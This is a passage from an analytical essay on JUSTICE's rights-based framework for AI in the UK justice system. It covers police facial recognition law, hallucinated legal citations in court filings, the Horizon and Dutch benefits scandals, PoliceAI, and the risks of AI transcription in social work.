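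The ruling leaves much undecided. It concerned a policy adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal was planned.

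The police threatened Thompson, an innocent man, with arrest because of a machine's mistake, and the court found no breach. His case suggests that human rights law does not cover everything that can go wrong. JUSTICE's duty to act responsibly goes further, since it would require the force to deal with the risk of false matches even where its written policy was lawful.

Courts can accept improved written policies that people who work with the law still find inadequate. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), agreed that the existing legal framework gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence. He was replying to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

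The government published its response on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute covering the police and other public bodies, with a single independent oversight body. Its announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology. The Home Office also promises independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and codes of practice for police and private businesses. It says it has tested a new algorithm for searching stored images and found no bias in it, and forces will be able to adopt it from 2027.

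These proposals would turn parts of JUSTICE's second requirement into law, including the power to stop the use of facial recognition. They do less to limit when the police may start using it. The Home Office says that officers will use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area", a condition that almost any busy street would meet. In support of the technology, it cites figures from fixed cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% against the previous year, but this comparison alone cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

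William Webster, the current watchdog, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but said the government had not explained how it would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use is acceptable, or whether the new body would have enough money. On 17 November 2026, he was still waiting for ministers to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

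### Legal research and invented cases

The main danger with lawyers' research tools is different, because a court may rely on law that does not exist. Adams Bhatti writes that research at Stanford University found such tools "frequently generated fabricated case citations and inaccurate legal interpretations". In the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions on American law to several products. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in 43%.

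The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Most of the failures in the specialist tools involved real cases that the tools had misread or misapplied, so "fabricated case citations" is the less accurate part of Adams Bhatti's description. Misread cases may be more dangerous than fabricated ones, because a lawyer who checks only that a case exists will not notice the mistake.

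Those rates are now out of date. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal products with practising lawyers on 200 American research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vals AI did not test Lexis or Westlaw, and developers have released much stronger models since. Comparing AI with lawyers is also the right way to answer JUSTICE's twelfth question, on whether an alternative would be better, and Magesh and colleagues did not do this.

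English courts have nevertheless seen several filings that cited invented cases. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court considered two examples together. A barrister had cited five non-existent authorities in a homelessness claim against Haringey council, though she denied using AI. In an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked it. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face proceedings for contempt of court. Later that year, the Upper Tribunal referred another barrister to his regulator for citing a fictitious immigration case that came from ChatGPT.

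These rulings support Adams Bhatti's warning about automation bias better than her warning about specialist research software. They also show that judges could enforce a lawyer's existing duty not to mislead the court without any new law on AI, whichever program wrote the citation. However, the judges found professional misconduct, not a violation of anyone's human rights.

### Computer evidence and benefit fraud

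Adams Bhatti uses the Post Office scandal to show how hard it is to challenge a computer, although Horizon, the accounting software involved, was not AI. Horizon's faults made money appear to be missing from branches, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters based on its data. The law presumed that Horizon had worked properly, and defendants could not prove otherwise.

That is a fair use of the example, but the presumption was only part of the injustice. In *Hamilton* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's reliability or disclose what it knew about the faults. The judges held that these failures had made fair trials impossible. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

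The presumption dates from the 1999 repeal of a rule that required prosecutors to show a computer was working properly. On 21 January 2025, nine days before JUSTICE published its framework, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it. The issue matters more for AI than it did for Horizon, because an engineer can trace the errors in an accounting program but may find no fault behind an AI model's mistake.

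The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was at least partly about an algorithm, but Adams Bhatti's report cites it only in a footnote, to support a warning that inaccurate AI in children's services could breach the right to family life. The Dutch system belonged to the tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay years of benefits. Some of their children went into care, but Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the accusations had made this more likely.

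The case would have worked better as an example of discrimination. The tax authority used a model to select applications for review, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The harm also came from officials, who applied a rule under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error, and from judges, who upheld that rule for years.

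Britain has since relaxed its law on automated decisions. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to forbid organisations from making significant decisions by machine alone, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most such decisions if people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Neither version would clearly have covered the Dutch model, because it only selected files for an official to examine. JUSTICE's framework would help to fill this gap, since its duty applies to any tool that influences a decision.

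### The registers

People cannot challenge a tool if they do not know it exists. Under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments should publish a record of each algorithm that affects the public, and ministers announced in February 2024 that this would become compulsory for central government. Adams Bhatti found only 23 records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025, the month she published, and also thought there were too few.

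The standard is government policy, not legislation, so a missing record does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Its compulsory part also excludes local police forces, which use some of the most intrusive tools. In a factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the government promises a separate public register run by PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing. The register is meant to explain what each tool does, why a force uses it, what risks the force has identified and how it reduces them.

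In June 2026, officials were still writing the policy on what forces must disclose. They expect it to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which cover material whose release could harm the prevention or detection of crime. Forces could therefore publish full entries for software that redacts documents but very little about software that tracks suspects. The government expects every chief constable to complete the register and says it "will act" against any who do not, but it has not said how.

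### Which examples show a breach of rights

Courts or regulators found breaches of individuals' legal rights in *Bridges*, the Horizon prosecutions and the Dutch benefits case. The COMPAS figures show unequal errors that an American court tolerated, and the Oakland study shows what an algorithm might have done. *Gender Shades* and the Stanford tests measured technical faults, which can lead to a breach only when somebody uses the tool on a person.

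In the three cases with a proven breach, officials had failed to examine their software, concealed its defects or given it information they had no right to use. These cases are good evidence for the duty to act responsibly, but much weaker evidence for the goal-led test, because tools for finding wanted people or detecting benefit fraud could easily pass it.

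## How was the report received, and what has JUSTICE built on it?

The legal press reported the framework without evaluating it. Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly*, Local Government Lawyer's *Law reform charity proposes rights-based framework for AI use in justice system* and Solicitors Journal's *First rights-based AI framework launched for UK justice system* all summarise the two requirements. These three articles and one in Scottish Legal News carry the same statement by Adams Bhatti about the "desperate need to improve the lives of ordinary people". All four also quote Stephanie Needleman, and none quotes anyone from outside JUSTICE.

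The Society for Computers and Law summarised the framework and highlighted its questions for developers. In *AI must uphold the rule of law, campaigners urge*, Fontes linked the framework to the government's rethink of computer evidence after the Post Office scandal. The article appeared on Legal Cheek, a news site for law students and young lawyers. Both articles brought the framework to the attention of lawyers who might use it, but they summarised it without endorsing it.

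### A former Lord Chancellor's alternative

Sir Robert Buckland, Lord Chancellor from 2019 to 2021, wrote that JUSTICE's standards "could be the benchmark" for using AI safely in the administration of justice (Buckland, 2025). But his working paper for Harvard Kennedy School, *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, only briefly summarises the framework before setting out his own rules for the work of judges and courts.

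He expects machines to decide some cases. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people across a broad range of fields) will arrive within a decade. He asks whether familiarity with AI will make more people readily consent to automated decisions in justice, and answers with "a resounding yes". There is some reason to doubt this. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, found that even limited use of AI to assist tribunals may make members of the public see the process as less fair and dignified.

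Buckland would sort cases into four tiers:

| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | Serious crime, constitutional challenges, cases involving children or mental illness |
| 1 | A person, with AI doing research and analysis | Moderate offences, larger civil claims, employment tribunals |
| 2 | AI, with human oversight | Minor traffic cases, small claims |
| 3 | AI alone | Uncontested parking fines, automatic statutory penalties |

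At first, nobody would have to accept a decision by AI, and anyone who did could appeal to a human judge. The system would have to pass cases beyond its competence to a person. It would also have to explain its decisions in plain language and flag wider patterns, such as a sudden rise in speeding tickets at one spot. Judges would check a random sample of its decisions, and legal experts would approve any significant change in how it made them. In England and Wales, a board of judges, lawyers and technologists would monitor all this.

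Buckland's safeguards are much narrower in scope than JUSTICE's, which apply to police cameras and legal chatbots as well as courts. But Buckland's are more definite, because they give the person affected a right to refuse and a right to appeal, while JUSTICE's twelve questions are for the people who build and buy the tool.

Buckland's scheme is weakest in uncontested cases. England and Wales have a fast-track process for minor offences, the single justice procedure, in which one magistrate decides the case from written evidence alone if the defendant pleads guilty or does not reply within 21 days. It received about 3.1 million cases between April 2019 and September 2023. Buckland cites a newspaper investigation that found a pensioner with Alzheimer's had been prosecuted this way over £3.34 owed to the vehicle licensing agency. He blames such cases on human failings more than on the procedure.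 But his safeguard relies on software detecting words such as "hospital" in a defendant's statement, so it cannot identify people who are too ill to send one.

He also worries that lawyers who knew how a sentencing system worked would coach their clients to suit it. He proposes giving judges a detailed explanation of each decision and defendants a general one. But he would publish both, in keeping with open justice, so the lawyers could still read the detailed version.

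Judges already work in something like Buckland's tier 1. They have had access to Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used it to summarise the parties' documents. The Ministry of Justice published a three-year AI Action Plan for Justice in July 2025 and set up a Justice AI Unit to carry it out.

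The ministry's aim of "swifter, fairer, and more accessible justice" is close to JUSTICE's goals, but there is little evidence on whether the ministry's tools achieve it. Sargeant, who had also worked on JUSTICE's report, mapped 45 tools in use or development in administrative, civil and family justice, and found public evaluations of only a small minority. Those evaluations relied on staff's own estimates of time saved. She found no UK study of how AI affected people when it helped to triage, advise on or decide their cases. If the goal-led test requires evidence of results, hardly any of these tools can yet be shown to pass it.

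### Standards for police AI

JUSTICE had promised to develop its framework for each area of justice, and it turned to policing first. In JUSTICE's *AI in policing*, published on 2 December 2025, the charity drew five lessons from research in the UK and abroad:

- **Fitness for purpose:** a tool must work, and work in the setting where the police use it.
- **Competent, ethical and lawful use:** human oversight must be real, informed and supported.
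- **Understanding impacts:** forces must evaluate tools both before and after they deploy them.
- **Proportionate and effective safeguards:** there must be clear limits, someone to hold accountable, and redress.
- **Public participation:** people must be able to see what the police are doing and have a say in it.

The US examples show what happens without these things. Utah signed a $20.7 million contract with a company called Banjo for a crime-detection system, and auditors later found that the system lacked the AI Banjo had advertised, according to The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police ‘AI wild west’*. Software that drafts police statements from body-camera audio has added an officer who was not at the scene, and some prosecutors now refuse its drafts.

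JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025) also contrasts one gunshot detector's claimed accuracy of 97% with an independent figure of 14%. The gap may be partly because reviewers of such systems often count an alert as correct only if officers find evidence of a shooting, and a lack of shell casings does not prove that nobody fired. A police force would still want to know both figures before buying a detector.

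The lessons restate much of the January duty to act responsibly. The new proposal is for an independent central body that would set mandatory technical and governance standards for the 43 police forces in England and Wales, where chief constables now choose their own technology. The body would include a citizens' panel or assembly, and would help forces test tools against the standards and write the standards into their contracts with suppliers. JUSTICE also wants Parliament to pass a law on biometrics, such as facial recognition, that covers the police, other public bodies and private companies.

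The standards would be statutory codes of practice, on the model of the Forensic Science Regulator. Under a 2021 Act, that regulator can investigate a laboratory, order it to stop work that puts the course of justice at substantial risk, and ask a court for an injunction if it refuses. Courts can consider a breach of the code when they weigh evidence. In its response to a Home Office consultation on biometrics, JUSTICE (2026) asked for similar powers over facial recognition and related tools, including the power to make organisations hand over information.

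This would supply most of what the January framework lacked, because someone other than a tool's seller or user could judge whether the tool's risks were significant and enforce that judgment. The Justice Gap reports that JUSTICE wants the body to use a "Kitemark", named after the British quality mark for products. If forces could buy only approved tools, suppliers would have a commercial reason to meet the standards, even though the Human Rights Act does not usually bind them.

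But a product standard would not control how officers use the product. *Police use of AI*, an article by Cardoso (2026) for the human rights group Liberty, describes a Derbyshire detective who allegedly gave a chatbot biased prompts, asking it to maximise the effect of victims' statements and to prepare briefings that would get prosecutors to authorise charges. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. Preventing this takes training and supervision, so JUSTICE was right to propose governance standards too.

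Cardoso also gives a good reason not to let police forces oversee themselves. Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council put data on more than 90% of Bristol's population into a database and used it to build predictive models, some of which gave people risk scores. They did not tell the public, although a police ethics committee had warned them in 2016 that they must. The force said it had an ethics group to review its AI, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had never met, because nobody had identified a model that raised ethical issues. The developers shut down two of the scoring models after years of use because they found the scores inaccurate or unfit for operational use.

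JUSTICE praised West Midlands Police's ethics committee in January 2025, but an ethics committee can review only the uses of AI it knows about. Later that year, officers in the same force failed to check false output from Copilot that went into the intelligence behind a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans.

JUSTICE's own design also creates a tension by having one body coordinate innovation and procurement as well as standards and oversight. Staff who had helped a police force choose a tool might be reluctant to condemn it, so the body would need to keep its inspectors separate from its advisers.

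### Is PoliceAI the body JUSTICE asked for?

Alex Murray, then a director at the National Crime Agency and the police chiefs' lead on AI, publicly backed JUSTICE's call for a central body. His support matters because the police would have to follow its rules. He had his own reasons for backing it, warning of lost public trust but also that policing "risks falling behind" if it did not act.

Eight weeks later, the government's white paper on police reform announced PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing. The centre formally opened on 10 June 2026 with Murray as interim director. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council release *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), it has about 50 staff and £75 million from the Home Office over three years. Its job is to identify, test and roll out AI tools and training for all 43 forces. One tool, which prepares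 and checks case files of evidence, is due for national use in 2027.

PoliceAI is not independent. It grew out of the police chiefs' own AI programme, the College of Policing hosts it, and the government plans to make it part of a new National Police Service. The NPCC also did not mention any power to stop a force from using a tool. PoliceAI can make good practice easier by offering forces software it has already tested, but chief constables can apparently still buy something else.

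In its *Policing White Paper* (2026), a commentary on the government's plans, JUSTICE welcomed the centre but said it had to be independent. As well as the planned register of tools, it wanted governance standards, public evaluations, impact assessments and continuing public participation. Cardoso made the same complaint more bluntly, writing that PoliceAI has expertise but "needs to have power".

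*Police.AI*, a commentary for the defence and security think tank RUSI, instead treats the centre mainly as a way to buy technology better, and recommends a partnership with industry from the outset. It also warns that centralisation concentrates risk. The Home Office's national police database, for example, was years late by 2021, and its cost had risen by 68% to £1.1 billion. A faulty case-file tool in one force would damage prosecutions in one area, but PoliceAI could spread the fault to all 43 forces.

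The government has in effect split JUSTICE's proposed body in two. PoliceAI deals with every kind of police AI but has no evident power over police forces. The biometrics regulator the Home Office promised in November 2026 could seek injunctions. However, its remit would presumably exclude the case-file tool, which does not identify anyone by their body or behaviour. Neither body has the citizens' panel that JUSTICE wanted built into the system.

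### Transcription and the missing audio

In January 2025, Adams Bhatti said AI transcription could make courts more open by helping them publish more judgments. JUSTICE was much more worried about transcription in its 10 September 2026 paper on social workers who use AI to record and write up their conversations with families. The technology is similar, but courts normally keep the recording when they transcribe a hearing.

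These write-ups already reach judges. In a lecture that the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) published in April, the speaker said that family court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools.

Ellen Lefley, by then JUSTICE's deputy legal director, explained the problem, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*. When the sound is poor or there is a long silence, some tools use a large language model to infer what is missing. This makes the text more plausible but also more likely to contain invented words. Some tools then delete the audio within 30 days as standard.

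Lefley's main example comes from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. One AI summary stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not. Before a court can place a child in care, it must find that the child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm, and a parent's suicidal thoughts could be part of that case. If the parent denies having expressed such thoughts, the judge has no recording to check. A parent who did express them could also deny it, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise.

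JUSTICE's framework works well on this example. The first requirement is to establish what the tool is for. Many social workers say the tool saves them time, and one who isn't taking notes can give a family more attention. But *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the institute, which interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils, found that assessments of the tools put efficiency ahead of results for people. Saving time is not one of the framework's three goals, so councils would need to show that families get better or quicker decisions.

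The second requirement identifies risks at all three levels. Hallucination is a technical risk, wrongly removing a child does irreversible harm to individuals, and courts will lose public trust if they cannot settle what someone said. The usual safeguard is for the social worker to check and sign off the text. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* confirms that social workers have caught serious errors this way. But some spend an hour checking while others skim the text in minutes, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care community interest company's summary of the institute's findings. The tools also make mistakes with accents and dialects, so some families may face more risk than others.

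Keeping the audio is a better safeguard, and the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress its importance in their joint procedure for criminal cases. Thirty days is far too short for family justice, where care proceedings alone can take up to 26 weeks and may begin long after the recorded conversation. But storing recordings of families in distress threatens their privacy, and data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need. The framework does not rank fair hearings above privacy. A sensible compromise would be to keep the audio while court action remains a realistic possibility and restrict who can listen to it.

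If software wrote a sentence in a social worker's notes and she skimmed it among dozens of others, she may have no memory to check it against. Handwritten notes never came with a recording either, and judges have always had to decide whom to believe when parents disputed them. But a social worker who wrote her own notes could give evidence about sentences she had chosen herself.

Legal Futures reports that JUSTICE recommended system-wide discussions among judges, lawyers, social workers, regulators and affected families to settle the right standards. This is milder than the January 2025 framework, which calls for a pause when someone finds a significant risk to human rights. Lefley said it was "unrealistic" to expect suppliers to change these tools voluntarily. The framework had made suppliers share the duty to act responsibly, but JUSTICE's later work relies more on rules that others set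 for them.

### Facial recognition and criminal trials

JUSTICE's February 2026 response on biometrics takes the same approach and sets out red lines that the January 2025 report called for but did not specify. JUSTICE proposed that the law should forbid the police to use these technologies unless they meet statutory conditions. Each use would have to be necessary and proportionate, aim to prevent or detect serious harm, and be based on reasonable suspicion tied to the particular deployment. The method would also need a sound scientific basis, which would exclude software meant to infer people's intentions from their faces. For the riskiest uses, such as live facial recognition, the police would need independent permission in advance.

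JUSTICE also asked ministers to pause the deployment of 40 new facial recognition vans until the consultation ended, and to consider placing legal duties directly on the companies that supply the technology.

JUSTICE is currently working on disclosure, the process by which prosecutors decide what evidence to share with the defence. Buckland blames much of the delay in the Crown Court on the time it takes to review digital material by hand, and an official review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended changing the law to reflect the need for AI in this work. AI could make disclosure much faster, but if it overlooks the one message that supports an alibi, the defence may never learn that the message exists, much as sub-postmasters did not learn what the Post Office knew about Horizon.

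JUSTICE is also advising on mock trials with AI-produced evidence, run by PROBabLE Futures. PROBabLE Futures (2026) describes itself as a four-year, £4.2 million research project on probabilistic AI systems across criminal justice. Mock trials can test whether lawyers know how to challenge a probability and whether jurors mistake it for a fact, without putting a real defendant at risk. JUSTICE is also seeking money for research on how victims could influence the design of AI in criminal justice, in addition to its roadmap to ratifying the AI convention and its study of legal chatbots.

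Most of this work concerns crime. JUSTICE lists no comparable report on AI in benefits, housing or immigration decisions, although Adams Bhatti wrote that administrative justice affects almost everyone.
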